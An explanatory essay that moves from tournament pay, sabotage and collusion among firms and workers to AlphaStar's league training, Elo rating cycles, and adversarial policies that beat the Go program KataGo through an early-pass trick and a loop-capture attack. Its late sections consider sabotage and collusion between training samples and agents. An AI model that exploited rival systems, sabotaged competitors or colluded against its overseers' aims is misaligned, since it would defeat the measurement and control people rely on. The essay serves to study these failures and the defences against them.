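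Competition authorities often let trade associations publish only industry totals, because firms that can see one another's output find it easier to enforce a cartel. Huck and colleagues concluded the opposite, because publishing each firm's output and profit made their markets more competitive and none of their groups managed to collude.

A much longer experiment weakens that advice. In *From Imitation to Collusion* (Friedman, Huck and colleagues, 2013), 72 students played 1,200 four-second periods in markets of two or three firms. The students did not know how profits depended on output, but saw everyone's output and profit after each period. In the two-firm markets, the median output per firm was 4.54 in the first 50 periods, between the Cournot equilibrium of 3 and the zero-profit level of 6. In the last 400 periods it was 0.28, close to the lowest output the experiment allowed, and the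 median price had risen from 14 to 107. Firms in the three-firm markets also ended below their equilibrium output, but did not reach full collusion.

Friedman and colleagues found that people stopped copying the most profitable rival and began to match their rivals' average output. They also tended to repeat changes that had raised their profit and reverse those that had lowered it. Matching makes collusion possible because a firm that cuts output can expect the others to follow, and a firm that expands soon loses its advantage once the others match it. The players had a reason to learn this because they were paid according to their own profits. Two firms scored only on their lead over each other would have no such reason, because both score zero whether each makes 3 units or 6.

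### An equation for selection by local comparison

The usual equation for evolving strategies, the replicator equation, compares a strategy's payoff with the average for the whole population. If *x*ᵢ is the share of the population that uses strategy *i*, and *g*ᵢⱼ is what a user of *i* earns against a user of *j*, then

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ × (Σⱼ *g*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ − average payoff in the population)

Morgan and Steiglitz instead compare each player with the opponent it has just faced. Karev (2024), in *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?*, gives their equation as

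d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ × Σⱼ (*g*ᵢⱼ − *g*ⱼᵢ)*x*ⱼ

A strategy now grows if its users, on average, earn more than their opponents. Suppose a very large population of firms meets in random pairs, each pair has its own market, and every firm makes either 4 or 5 units. Against an opponent that makes 4, a firm earns 16 by making 4 and 15 by making 5. Against an opponent that makes 5, it earns 12 by making 4 and 10 by making 5. Firms that make 4 therefore take over under the usual equation. Under the Morgan and Steiglitz equation, only meetings between different kinds of firm have an effect, and in those the firm that makes 5 earns 3 more than its opponent. The share *x* of firms that make 5 therefore grows at the rate 3*x*(1 − *x*) until every firm makes 5 and earns 10, when each would earn 16 if they all made 4.

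Morgan and Steiglitz also allow intermediate cases by replacing *g*ᵢⱼ − *g*ⱼᵢ with *g*ᵢⱼ − β*g*ⱼᵢ and subtracting the population average of this adjusted payoff. They call β the degree of spite. When β is 0, only a player's own payoff counts, and when β is 1, the opponent's payoff counts equally with the opposite sign.

Karev asks which degree of spite, β, would win if populations with different values of β competed. In one prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both would do better if neither did, the population with β = 0 won, while in another the population with β = 1 won. Two defectors in the second game each get −2, and subtracting part of an opponent's negative payoff makes a population grow faster. Adding 3 to every payoff would remove this advantage without changing who outscores whom, so the result is weak evidence about when spite is useful.

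### How the effect changes with population size

Schaffer's test leads to a value for β. Suppose *N* firms meet in random pairs, each pair again has its own market, and a newcomer succeeds if it earns more than the average of the other *N* − 1 firms. The newcomer's output affects only one of them, so by the accounting rule a stable output must maximize

own profit − rival's profit/(*N* − 1)

Therefore β is 1/(*N* − 1), Hamilton's negative relatedness with the sign reversed. Karev describes a model by Christian Hilbe in which individuals interact and reproduce in random groups of *N*. This model gives the rival's payoff the same relative weight.

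If the other firms each make *r* units, the newcomer's best output *q* satisfies 12 − 2*q* − *r* + *r*/(*N* − 1) = 0. At a stable output, *q* equals *r*, so *q* = 12/(3 − 1/(*N* − 1)).

| Number of firms, meeting in pairs | Weight on the rival's profit | Stable output per firm | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| 11 | 0.1 | 4.14 | 15.4 |
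| 101 | 0.01 | 4.01 | 15.9 |

With 11 firms, most of the loss has disappeared. But if all *N* firms sell in one market, a firm that expands lowers the price for every rival, and the incentive to outproduce them does not weaken as *N* grows. The largest producer earns the most as long as the price is above zero, so imitation still drives profits to zero. The firms have less to lose, however, because ordinary competition among many firms already keeps the price low. With ten firms, the Cournot price in this example is about 1.09.

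*Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games* generalizes the two-firm result. It defines an insuperable strategy as one that guarantees its user a payoff at least as high as the opponent's. Making 6 units is an example, because the firm's lead is then (6 − *q*₂)², which is never negative. The paper proves that at least one player has an insuperable strategy in every two-player game, and that both do if the game is symmetric. When a symmetric game has only two strategies, we can find the insuperable one by checking which earns more against the other. The payoffs when both players use the same strategy don't affect the result, which is why an insuperable strategy can be so bad for a population that adopts it.

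The paper also calculates how large a population must be before the strategy with the better absolute payoff has the advantage. In its model, each individual plays every other and reproduces with probability proportional to its payoff. In a population of two, with one firm making 5 units and the other making 4, the descendants of the firm making 5 take over with probability 15/(15 + 12), or about 56%, compared with 50% if payoffs made no difference. For these two outputs, the paper's formula shows that selection favours making 5 in populations smaller than three and making 4 in populations larger than six.

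The critical size can be larger, as in a simulation of the hawk-dove game, where two animals compete for a prize worth 3. A hawk takes the whole prize from a dove, two doves share it, and two hawks fight, which takes 10 from their combined payoff and leaves each with −3.5 on average. A single hawk had a better than neutral chance of taking over in populations of up to 13 individuals, and a worse than neutral chance in larger ones.

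In a public goods game, as in a single market, one player's action affects everyone. Suppose four players can each put 1 into a pot, and the organizer multiplies the total by 5 and divides it equally among them. If all contribute, each gains 4. If one holds back, that player gains 3.75 and the others gain 2.75, so selection favours holding back even though it lowers that player's own gain by 0.25. With more than five players, holding back also raises a player's own payoff, because each contribution of 1 returns less than 1 to the contributor. Contributors are therefore at a disadvantage in populations of any size.

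Spite can also become more common as a population grows. Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty (2025), in *Prejudice driven spite*, simulated the ultimatum game in populations of 10, 20 and 100. Players counted as spiteful if they made low offers but demanded high ones. Some were also prejudiced, treating other prejudiced players better and everyone else worse. Spite was rarer in larger populations when prejudice was weak, but more common in them once prejudice passed a threshold. Above that threshold, with strong selection, about half of a population of 100 was spiteful. This happens because two prejudiced spiteful players then improve their offers and lower their demands enough to reach a deal with each other. The deal gives them a good absolute payoff, an advantage that does not shrink as the population grows.

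## Workers paid by rank

Many firms make their employees compete, for example by promoting the best of several managers. Unlike hens and bacteria, employees can foresee how working harder or harming a colleague will affect their pay, and they can agree to do neither.

### How a prize can replace pay for output

Economists call a contest that awards prizes by rank a tournament. In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1981), Lazear and Rosen compared tournaments with piece rates, which pay a fixed amount for each unit of output. They proved that if workers do not mind risk, a tournament can produce the same effort as a piece rate at the same average pay.

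In their model, two workers compete for a winner's prize *W*₁ and a loser's prize *W*₂. Each worker's output is effort plus luck, and the higher output wins. A worker adds effort until the cost of one more unit equals its expected return:

cost of one more unit of effort = (*W*₁ − *W*₂) × increase in the chance of winning

Effort therefore depends on the gap between the prizes. Raising both prizes by the same amount makes people more willing to enter the contest, but it doesn't make them work harder.

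Suppose each unit of effort produces output worth 10 to the firm, and *μ* units of effort cost the worker *μ*²/2. One more unit then costs about *μ*, so a worker paid a piece rate of 10 chooses 10 units of effort and earns 100 on average. Now suppose the firm instead runs a tournament between two workers with prizes of 200 and 0, and one more unit of effort raises the chance of winning by 5 percentage points when both try equally hard. That unit is worth 200 × 0.05 = 10 to the worker, so effort is again 10 and average pay is again 100. If luck mattered more and the extra unit added only 2.5 points, the gap between the prizes would have to be 400 to produce the same effort.

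Lazear and Rosen used the model to explain why a vice-president's salary might triple on promotion to president, even though the person's skill does not triple that day. The president's salary also motivates everyone who hopes to get the job. They observed that salespeople, whose output is easy to count, usually earn piece rates, while executives, whose output is harder to measure, compete for promotion.

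Tournaments have a further advantage when workers dislike risk and some of the same luck affects them all. Bengt Holmström showed in 1982 that comparing workers is useful only if their results carry information about this shared luck. In *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, Jerry Green and Nancy Stokey found that the best individual contracts beat the best tournament if there is no shared luck, but the tournament does better if shared luck varies enough.

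Suppose a worker's output depends partly on personal luck, with variance σ², and partly on luck shared with colleagues, with variance τ². Luck therefore adds σ² + τ² to the variance of that output. Subtracting the average output of *n* colleagues cancels the shared luck but adds the colleagues' personal luck, so the noise variance becomes σ² + σ²/*n*. The difference is less noisy than the worker's output alone if τ² is greater than σ²/*n*. With one colleague, τ² has to be greater than σ², but with ten it only has to be greater than a tenth of σ².

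### Adding sabotage to the model

Lazear and Rosen assumed that contestants do not communicate or collude and cannot harm one another. In *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, Lazear (1989) allowed contestants to harm one another. Personnel managers often defended fairly equal pay as good for harmony, and Lazear showed that it can also be efficient, because smaller pay differences reduce uncooperative behaviour when workers are rewarded relative to one another.

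Tachibanaki and Takeuchi (2004), in *Treatment of Hawks and Doves*, set out a version of this model for two workers:

output = own effort − harm done by the rival + luck

The first worker's chance of winning depends on the difference between the two outputs. One unit of harm reduces the rival's output by 1, which improves that chance as much as one more unit of effort. The worker therefore increases both until

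cost of one more unit of effort = cost of one more unit of harm = (*W*₁ − *W*₂) × increase in the chance of winning

A larger prize gap raises the right-hand side. If each further unit of effort or harm burdens the worker more than the last, the worker responds by increasing both.

In the same example, suppose *θ* units of harm cost the worker 5*θ*²/2, five times the cost of the same amount of effort. With a prize gap of 200, each worker adds effort and harm until one more unit of either would cost 10, and so chooses 10 units of effort and 2 of harm. The last column of the table gives the value of a worker's output minus the cost of their effort and harm.

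| Scheme | Effort | Harm | Output per worker | Value minus costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate of 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Prize gap of 200, harm impossible | 10 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Prize gap of 200, harm possible | 10 | 2 | 8 | 20 |
| Prize gap of 133, harm possible | 6.7 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 26.7 |
| Prize gap of 100, harm possible | 5 | 1 | 4 | 25 |

Both workers do the same amount of harm, so each still wins half the time and neither gains from it. The best gap when harm is possible is 133, two-thirds of the best gap without it. More generally, if harm costs *k* times as much as effort, the best gap is (*k* − 1)/(*k* + 1) of the original, which falls to zero when harm costs the same as effort. In this example, the piece rate is better than any tournament unless measuring individual output costs more than 23.3 per worker.

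With three or more contestants, each can choose whom to harm, and the strongest rival is usually the best target. *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation* (Münster, 2006) analyzes how this affects a firm that uses a tournament to find its ablest employee. If a unit of harm destroys the same amount of output whoever the victim is, and the effort it takes depends only on the total harm a contestant does, everyone shifts harm towards whichever rival is most likely to win. When all contestants harm all their rivals to some extent, this continues until everyone has the same chance of winning, so the tournament is no better than a lottery at finding the ablest employee.

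The most able contestants may also stay out of the contest because they expect the most sabotage, in which case the firm is certain to promote someone less able. Münster notes that the lottery result holds only if abilities do not differ too much. He also suggests that his model could explain why some studies of workplace bullying find that victims are more conscientious and achievement-oriented than their colleagues.

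### Experiments on harm between contestants

In *Sabotage in Tournaments* (2011), Christine Harbring and Bernd Irlenbusch tested the main prediction in a laboratory experiment with repeated tournaments. Participants acting as principals chose the prizes, and those acting as agents chose how much effort to make and how much to sabotage one another. Agents made more effort and sabotaged more when the gap between the prizes was wider, as in Lazear's model. Principals chose tournaments more often when sabotage was impossible.

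Two of their other findings have no counterpart in the model. People sabotaged less when the instructions called it "sabotage", and when principals and agents could talk and agreed on nearly equal prizes and higher output.

In an experiment published in 2010, Jeffrey Carpenter, Peter Matthews and John Schirm had participants stuff envelopes and, in some versions, report the quantity and quality of each other's work. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe how participants under-reported their rivals' performance. Prizes for rank increased effort only when participants could not under-report. When they could, they expected their rivals to cheat them and worked less.

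Dugar and Kamei (2025), in *Pay Inequity and Peer Dynamics*, ran a similar test with 630 people in rural West Bengal who had packed fruit or vegetables for a living. They worked in groups of three, and each had three minutes to pack tomatoes into a basket as fully and carefully as possible. The winner in each group earned 600, 800 or 1,000 rupees, and the other two earned 400, 300 or 200 each, respectively, so every group received 1,400 rupees. A typical local daily wage was 400 to 600 rupees.

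A packer's score was the number of tomatoes multiplied by a quality rating between 0 and 1. In some sessions an outside expert judged the baskets. In others each packer's two rivals judged them, and the researchers averaged their counts and ratings. If the rivals report 100 and 120 tomatoes and ratings of 0.6 and 0.8, the score is 110 × 0.7 = 77. If the second rival instead reports 60 tomatoes and a rating of 0.4, the score drops to 80 × 0.5 = 40. Each packer judged both rivals and so could lower the score of everyone they were compared with. The expert also rated the baskets in the peer-judged sessions, without the packers' knowledge, so Dugar and Kamei could measure how far peers had marked one another down.

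When the expert decided the winner, a larger prize gap made people pack more tomatoes, though less carefully. After trying two prize gaps, nearly all of them chose to work under the larger one. When peers decided the winner, they under-reported both numbers and quality much more as the prize gap grew, which cancelled out the productivity gains. Most packers then chose the smaller gap, even in an extra version where the larger gap came with more total prize money.

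Honest differences of opinion between peers and the expert would not normally grow with the prize gap, so this is good evidence of deliberate under-reporting. The comparison between peer and expert judging is a little weaker, because those sessions took place in different months and mostly with people from different villages. The choices also contradict a prediction of Dugar and Kamei's basic model, that workers should prefer the smaller gap even with an expert judge because it gives the same average pay for less effort. Dugar and Kamei suggest that people may enjoy winning for its own sake.

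### Harm to rivals outside experiments

Employees rarely record acts of sabotage, so there is little direct evidence from ordinary workplaces. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite a survey by Robert Drago and Gerald Garvey in which Australian employees helped one another less if their pay depended on relative performance. They also quote an engineer at Microsoft, which then ranked employees against their colleagues, who said people would "openly sabotage other people's efforts". The methods included withholding information. One engineer's account doesn't show how common this was, but it illustrates that people can sabotage colleagues without damaging anything.

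Sport provides better records because referees write down fouls. Spanish football raised the reward for a win from two league points to three in 1995. Luis Garicano and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta found that teams then fielded more attackers and more defenders, and committed more fouls. In some British horse races, stronger horses carry extra weight to even up the field. Alasdair Brown and Subhasish Chowdhury found that jockeys in these races were more likely to obstruct other horses. Sabotage is more rewarding in a close contest because a small setback to one competitor is more likely to change the finishing order.

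Some chief executives' pay depends on how their company's shares perform relative to those of similar firms. Matthew Bloomfield, Mirko Heinle and Oscar Timmermans reported in 2024 that companies with this arrangement often publish information that lowers those firms' share prices. The information tended to affect the firms whose losses would benefit the chief executive most. This suggests deliberate sabotage, although accurate bad news about a competitor can still be useful to investors.

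### Fruit pickers who slowed down together

Relative pay can also lead people to hold back for one another's benefit. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2005), in *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives*, studied a British fruit farm that changed its pay scheme during the picking season. At first, the pay per kilo depended on the average amount that everyone in the same field picked that day:

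a worker's pay = target wage × own output/average output in the field

Suppose there are four pickers and the target wage is 8 an hour.

| Kilos picked per hour | First picker's pay | Each other picker's pay |
|---|---|---|
| All pick 6 | 8 | 8 |
| First picks 9, others pick 6 | 10.67 | 7.11 |
| All pick 9 | 8 | 8 |
| All pick 4 | 8 | 8 |

A picker who speeds up takes money from the other three, because total pay stays at 32. If all four speed up or slow down together, their pay doesn't change. The pickers as a group therefore do best by working slowly, but each can gain by working faster than the rest.

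Later in the season the farm switched to an ordinary piece rate, under which one person's work had no effect on anyone else's pay. The average picker's productivity rose by at least 50%. Bandiera and colleagues concluded that under relative pay, workers had taken some account of how their effort lowered others' pay.

Two comparisons support this explanation. Under relative pay, people picked less when more of their friends were working alongside them, but under piece rates this made no difference on average. Workers also did not hold back for one another when picking fruit that grew on tall, dense plants, which hid them from people in neighbouring rows. Someone who simply cared about their friends' pay would have held back there too, so the pickers seem to have restrained themselves because others could notice and respond if they did not.

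The farm changed everyone's pay scheme at the same time, so experience or conditions later in the season could explain some of the overall increase. They would not easily explain why restraint depended on friendship and visibility. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2009), in *Social Incentives in the Workplace*, later found that friends can affect productivity even when one worker's output does not affect another's pay. People worked faster beside friends who were more able than they were. Friendship can also help workers coordinate when relative pay gives them a reason to.

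Dugar and Kamei, among others, cite the fruit study as evidence of sabotage. Sabotage might also have reduced output, but then friends would presumably have picked more when they worked together, because they would have sabotaged one another less. They picked less, which fits collusion.

The pay formula also gave them little reason to sabotage. In a field of 40 people who each pick 6 kilos an hour, ruining one kilo of a neighbour's fruit would raise a worker's pay by about 0.4%, while picking one more kilo would raise it by about 16%. As under the accounting rule, harming a single rival barely changes the average of a large group.

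The pickers and the tomato packers had similar reasons to want others to do badly, but their working conditions were very different. The packers judged anonymous strangers they would not be grouped with again, and could lower a rival's score by writing down a smaller number. The pickers met repeatedly, had friends in the field and could often see who was working fast. The two settings also differed in many other ways, so comparing them doesn't prove that contact causes collusion. But firms that met repeatedly in the laboratory markets of Friedman and colleagues also learned to collude.

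### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Chowdhury and Gürtler sort most remedies for sabotage into those that reduce its benefits and those that increase its costs. The best-tested remedy is to reduce the prize gap. Several laboratory experiments and the studies of Spanish football and Indian packers all found more harm when the rewards for winning were larger. But a smaller gap also reduces effort, and it may not eliminate sabotage, as the fixed-wage experiment by Charness and colleagues showed.

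Tachibanaki and Takeuchi looked for evidence that real firms narrow their pay gaps for this reason. They used a survey to estimate the share of "hawks", meaning aggressive and uncooperative employees, at five large Japanese companies. Companies with more hawks had smaller pay differences among employees in their thirties (a correlation of −0.51) but larger differences among those in their forties (0.71). With only five companies, neither figure is reliable.

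Judo provides some evidence that penalties reduce sabotage. Loukas Balafoutas and colleagues compared the 2007 and 2009 world championships. Between the two, a rule change allowed each competitor one act of illegal obstruction without a penalty, and such acts became more common. The threat of retaliation also deters sabotage in laboratory contests, but only if victims know who harmed them and will meet that person again. Retaliation can also escalate the harm, as it did in an experiment by Friedel Bolle and colleagues where people retaliated against retaliation.

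Measuring results independently prevents false reports instead of punishing them. In the Indian experiment, the packers could not alter the expert's judgment, and larger prizes then increased output as intended. Independent measurement works only against false reports, so even an accurate count of tomatoes would not stop a packer from tampering with a rival's basket.

Lazear suggested keeping contestants in different places, but Chowdhury and Gürtler cite no direct test of this. The Indian experiment shows one limit of separation: packers worked at separate stations, facing the wall and forbidden to talk, but could still harm one another through their ratings. The fruit study suggests that separation may help against collusion, because workers who could not see one another did not hold back effort.

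There is also little evidence that adding contestants helps. Chowdhury and Gürtler discuss only one experiment on contest size, the one by Harbring and Irlenbusch in which sabotage hit every opponent, so it does not test the case in which adding contestants should help.

Hiding interim results has better support. In a contest with several rounds, people who can see who is ahead tend to sabotage the leader, so doing well early becomes a disadvantage. Oliver Gürtler and colleagues found in a laboratory experiment that people worked harder in the early rounds when they could not see the standings. Hiding the standings doesn't help if everyone already knows who the strongest contestant is.

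### What may not carry over to trained models

The fruit pickers slowed down because effort was tiring. A policy in training has no such reason to hold back unless its reward includes something comparable, such as a penalty for long answers. GRPO would also work against this kind of collusion, because the update would reinforce whatever one sample did to outperform the rest of its group. The pickers were also tempted to outperform one another, but anyone who did could expect a response from colleagues the next day. Samples that exist for one task and cannot observe one another can't respond in this way, though agents that can communicate may cooperate, as some of OpenAI's did in 2026.

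Foresight also matters less in training than it does for workers. The people in the envelope experiment worked less because they expected to be cheated, and a penalty can deter someone who has never received one. A policy that cannot reason about consequences changes only after those consequences have affected its score, so a penalty for sabotage has no effect unless some sample in training tries sabotage and is penalized. A language model is an intermediate case, since it may read a rule against sabotage and follow it without having broken it.

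Harbring and Irlenbusch's participants presumably sabotaged less when the instructions used the word "sabotage" because they were ashamed or knew that others would disapprove. A language model may also react to the word, because it has learned from human writing how people regard sabotage, but their experiment did not test this. The word cannot affect a network that plays a game from numerical inputs, because those inputs contain no words.

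Narrowing the gap between prizes is the best-supported way to reduce sabotage among workers, but it would not work in GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any change in the scale of the rewards. To weaken the competition, a designer has to change how the algorithm calculates advantages, for example by using a baseline from outside the group.

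## AlphaStar's league and Elo ratings

A baseline from outside the group is hard to find for an agent that plays a competitive game, because the evidence of the agent's strength is its results against other agents. The choice of opponents therefore affects both what the agent learns and how strong it appears.

### How a rating changes after a match

Arpad Elo's formula for a match between players A and B is

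A's expected score = 1/(1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. If A has 1600 points and B has 1400, A's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^−0.5), or about 0.76. A 200-point lead therefore means that A should take about 76% of the available points. After the match,

new rating = old rating + *K* × (actual score − expected score)

where *K* is usually 16 or 32. With *K* at 32, A gains 32 × 0.24 = 7.7 points by winning and B loses the same number. If B wins, 24.3 points move the other way. If A really does win 76% of the time, these gains and losses cancel out and the ratings stay where they are on average.

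Elo predictions depend only on the differences between players' ratings. Adding 500 to everyone's rating would not change any prediction, so a rating of 1600 has no meaning outside the pool of players that produced it.

Elo's formula also assumes that leads add up. If A leads B by 200 points and B leads C by 200, A leads C by 400 and should score 91% against C. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real games mostly have a consistent order of strength, but the leads do not add up. It notes that players have found cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, in games such as StarCraft II and Dota 2.

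### Ratings that change when the pool changes

Rock, paper and scissors form the simplest cycle. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) points out that an agent that always plays rock would get the same Elo rating as one that always plays paper or one that always plays scissors. The ratings predict an even match between rock and paper, although paper always wins.

The ratings separate if the pool contains more of one kind of agent. They settle at the values where each agent's predicted total score equals its actual total. The table shows these values when every agent plays every other equally often and the average rating is 0.

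| Agents in the pool | Rock's rating | Paper's rating | Scissors' rating | Predicted score of rock against paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Two scissors, one of each other | +92 | −92 | 0 | 74% |
| Ten scissors, one of each other | +384 | −384 | 0 | 99% |
| Two papers, one of each other | −92 | 0 | +92 | 37% |

Rock plays the same way in all four pools and always loses to paper. Its rating rises when the pool has more scissors and falls when it has more paper. Rock can therefore gain from which agents it is compared with, without playing better or harming any other agent. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that this can cause problems when Elo ratings are used to choose which agents to copy, as they can be in population-based training.

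They also found a cycle among real Go programs. One version of DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a second version in 70% of games, the second version beat a program called Zen in every game, and Zen beat the first version in 60% of games. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. An extended version of Elo, which gives each program two extra numbers to describe its place in a cycle, predicted the right favourite in all three.

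Their remedy for duplicated agents is Nash averaging, which finds a mix of agents that no other mix can beat on average and rates every agent by its results against that mix. With two scissors in the pool, the mix is one third rock, one third paper and one sixth each of the scissors, so all four agents are rated 0 and the extra copy makes no difference. However, a small change in results can alter the mix abruptly, and the method covers only two-player zero-sum games. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) proposes a rating that is also unaffected by copies but applies to games in general.

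### Why self-play can go round in circles

In self-play, an agent trains against its own latest version, which keeps the opponent at a suitable level. The agent learns very little from an opponent that always loses, for the same reason that GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer is correct.

Self-play produces steady progress if beating the latest version also means beating all the earlier ones. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) proved in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that any symmetric zero-sum game between two players is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, each agent has a fixed strength, and the difference in strength determines the result. In the cyclic part, each agent's losses to some opponents balance its wins against others.

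If the cyclic part is large, an agent can keep beating its predecessor without getting any better overall. For example, an agent that plays rock learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version always beats the one before, but after three changes the agent is back where it started.

Balduzzi and colleagues compared self-play with methods that train against a population, using games in which players divide limited resources between several contests. The population methods did much better. The best one encouraged each agent to build on its strengths and ignore its weaknesses, so that the population as a whole covered more strategies.

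### How AlphaStar's league worked

AlphaStar, a DeepMind system from 2019, used a population to play StarCraft II. In this game, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. Each player controls one of three races with different units, and sees only part of what the opponent is doing. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes AlphaStar's training.

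AlphaStar's networks first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games. They then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Main agents also received extra rewards for following strategies taken from human games, and a penalty kept all agents close to human play.

From time to time, the system saved a frozen copy of each agent, whose parameters never changed again. These copies and the agents still in training formed the league. It had 12 agents in training, of three types:

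- Three main agents, one for each race, were the intended product. They played 35% of their matches against current main agents and 50% against all the frozen players. The remaining 15% were against past main exploiters and earlier main agents that they could no longer beat.
- Three main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the main agents. If the current main agents were too strong for them to learn from, they practised against earlier versions. The system saved a copy when an exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after a time limit, and then reset it to the imitation network.
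- Six league exploiters looked for strategies that beat every player in the league. The system saved them by a similar rule and reset them a quarter of the time.

The resets encouraged exploiters to find new attacks instead of refining old ones. Training lasted 44 days and produced almost 900 players.

The league chose each frozen opponent with a probability proportional to a weight, because choosing uniformly at random would waste many matches on players that the agent already beats. The weight was usually (1 − *x*) raised to some power, where *x* is the agent's chance of beating that opponent. This favours the hardest opponents. Main exploiters and struggling main agents used *x*(1 − *x*) instead, which favours opponents of similar strength.

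| Agent's chance of beating the opponent | Share of matches if chosen at random | Share with weight (1 − *x*)² | Share with weight *x*(1 − *x*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 25% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 25% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 25% | 71% | 32% |

With the first weighting, an agent cannot do well in training by beating weak players, because the league stops matching it against them. A rare strategy that beats the agent gets many matches even if only one player in the league uses it, whereas choosing opponents uniformly at random from 900 players would rarely select that player.

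### What each part contributed

The final agents played people online under anonymous accounts and ranked above 99.8% of active players on the European server. The networks trained only by imitation had ranked above 84%.

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the system in shorter training runs with one race on one map. They measured the main agents' Elo ratings against a fixed set of test agents. To measure how exploitable a league was, they also compared whole leagues by letting each choose its best mix of players against the other.

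| League | Main agents' Elo rating | Whole league's result against other leagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters too | 1824 | 62% |

Both kinds of exploiter improved the main agents as well as the league. They also tested ways of choosing opponents, this time without exploiters.

| Opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against any past version |
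|---|---|---|
| Latest version only (self-play) | 1519 | 46% |
| All past versions, chosen at random | 1143 | 69% |
| Past versions, mostly the hardest | 1273 | 70% |
| Half self-play, half the hardest past versions | 1540 | 71% |

The first and last rows differ by only 21 Elo points, but the agent trained by self-play alone had forgotten how to beat some of its predecessors. Elo ratings barely reflect this difference because they average over opponents. Training only against past versions prevented forgetting but produced much weaker agents.

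The league was only one cause of AlphaStar's success. Without any human data, the rating in these shorter runs fell to 149.

The full league contained about three million three-player cycles with at least one exploiter, where each player beat the next at least 70% of the time. Only about 200 cycles consisted entirely of main agents. Because newer main agents consistently beat older ones, a single rating describes them fairly well. It is a poor description of exploiters, which may beat the strongest agent in the league and lose to much weaker ones.

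### What the league rewards

In a match, each side's reward is the negative of the other's, so lowering the opponent's result helps an agent as much as raising its own, as it would for two firms scored only on their lead. In StarCraft, harming the opponent is the task. An agent is supposed to destroy its opponent's buildings, and the rules of the game limit the damage to the match. An agent that found a way to crash its opponent's program would receive the same +1, so this protection depends on the game software having no such vulnerability.

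Frozen players give further protection against sabotage. An agent can beat a frozen player but cannot make it worse, because the frozen player's parameters do not change between matches. If an agent's score depended on opponents that were still learning, the score could also rise because they had forgotten something or because the agent's behaviour had taught them bad habits.

But a frozen player cannot correct its mistakes either, so an agent can score well by learning one trick that works only against that player. Main exploiters do this to the current main agents. Nobody has to deploy an exploiter, so its success matters only as evidence of a weakness in the main agents. Its frozen copy then becomes an opponent that the main agents meet often until they can beat it.

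This works only for weaknesses that an exploiter finds. The online matches do not show how many weaknesses remained, because people did not know they were playing AlphaStar and could not study it over repeated games. Vinyals and colleagues say the matches did not directly measure how easily someone who played it repeatedly could exploit it. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later reported that exploiters trained to pursue specific goals were much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's exploiters were.

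### A Go champion that loses to a weak player

A more direct test came from Go. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by self-play without exploiters and plays far better than any human professional. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained new agents purely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. Main exploiters are trained in the same way, except that KataGo did not learn from its losses.

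Wang and colleagues' first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, that is, without looking ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. A simple rule against early passing stopped this completely. They then trained a second adversary against the protected program, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

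The second adversary lures KataGo into building a large loop of stones and then captures the whole loop. KataGo usually predicts a win with over 99% confidence, often until one move before the capture. KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it uses 4,096 search steps per move, but it lost 97.3% of games at that setting. It still lost 72% with ten million steps, which would take over an hour per move on good home equipment.

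The adversary beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs. Amateurs lose to professionals, and professionals lose to KataGo, so no set of ratings can put all four in the right order. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attack from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

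KataGo's developers changed its training so that a small share of games started from positions where the attack was under way. The original adversary soon lost almost every game. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the repaired program, it won 47% of games at 4,096 search steps.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The second defence alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The third was a new Go program built with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the old type had caused the problem. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

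| Defence | Search steps per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training from attack positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training from attack positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

All four adversaries used forms of the loop attack. Another adversary found an unrelated trick that makes KataGo give away two stones for no reason. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 steps.

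The nine-round defence is the most informative for AlphaStar, whose main agents and main exploiters take turns in much the same way. After nine rounds, KataGo beat every adversary it had trained against, but still often lost to the last one, which it had not trained against. Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate adversary without access to the intermediate versions. Using less than 5% of the defended program's computing power, it won 81% of games at 512 steps, but only 4% at 4,096. The defences made attacks take more computing power but did not prevent them.

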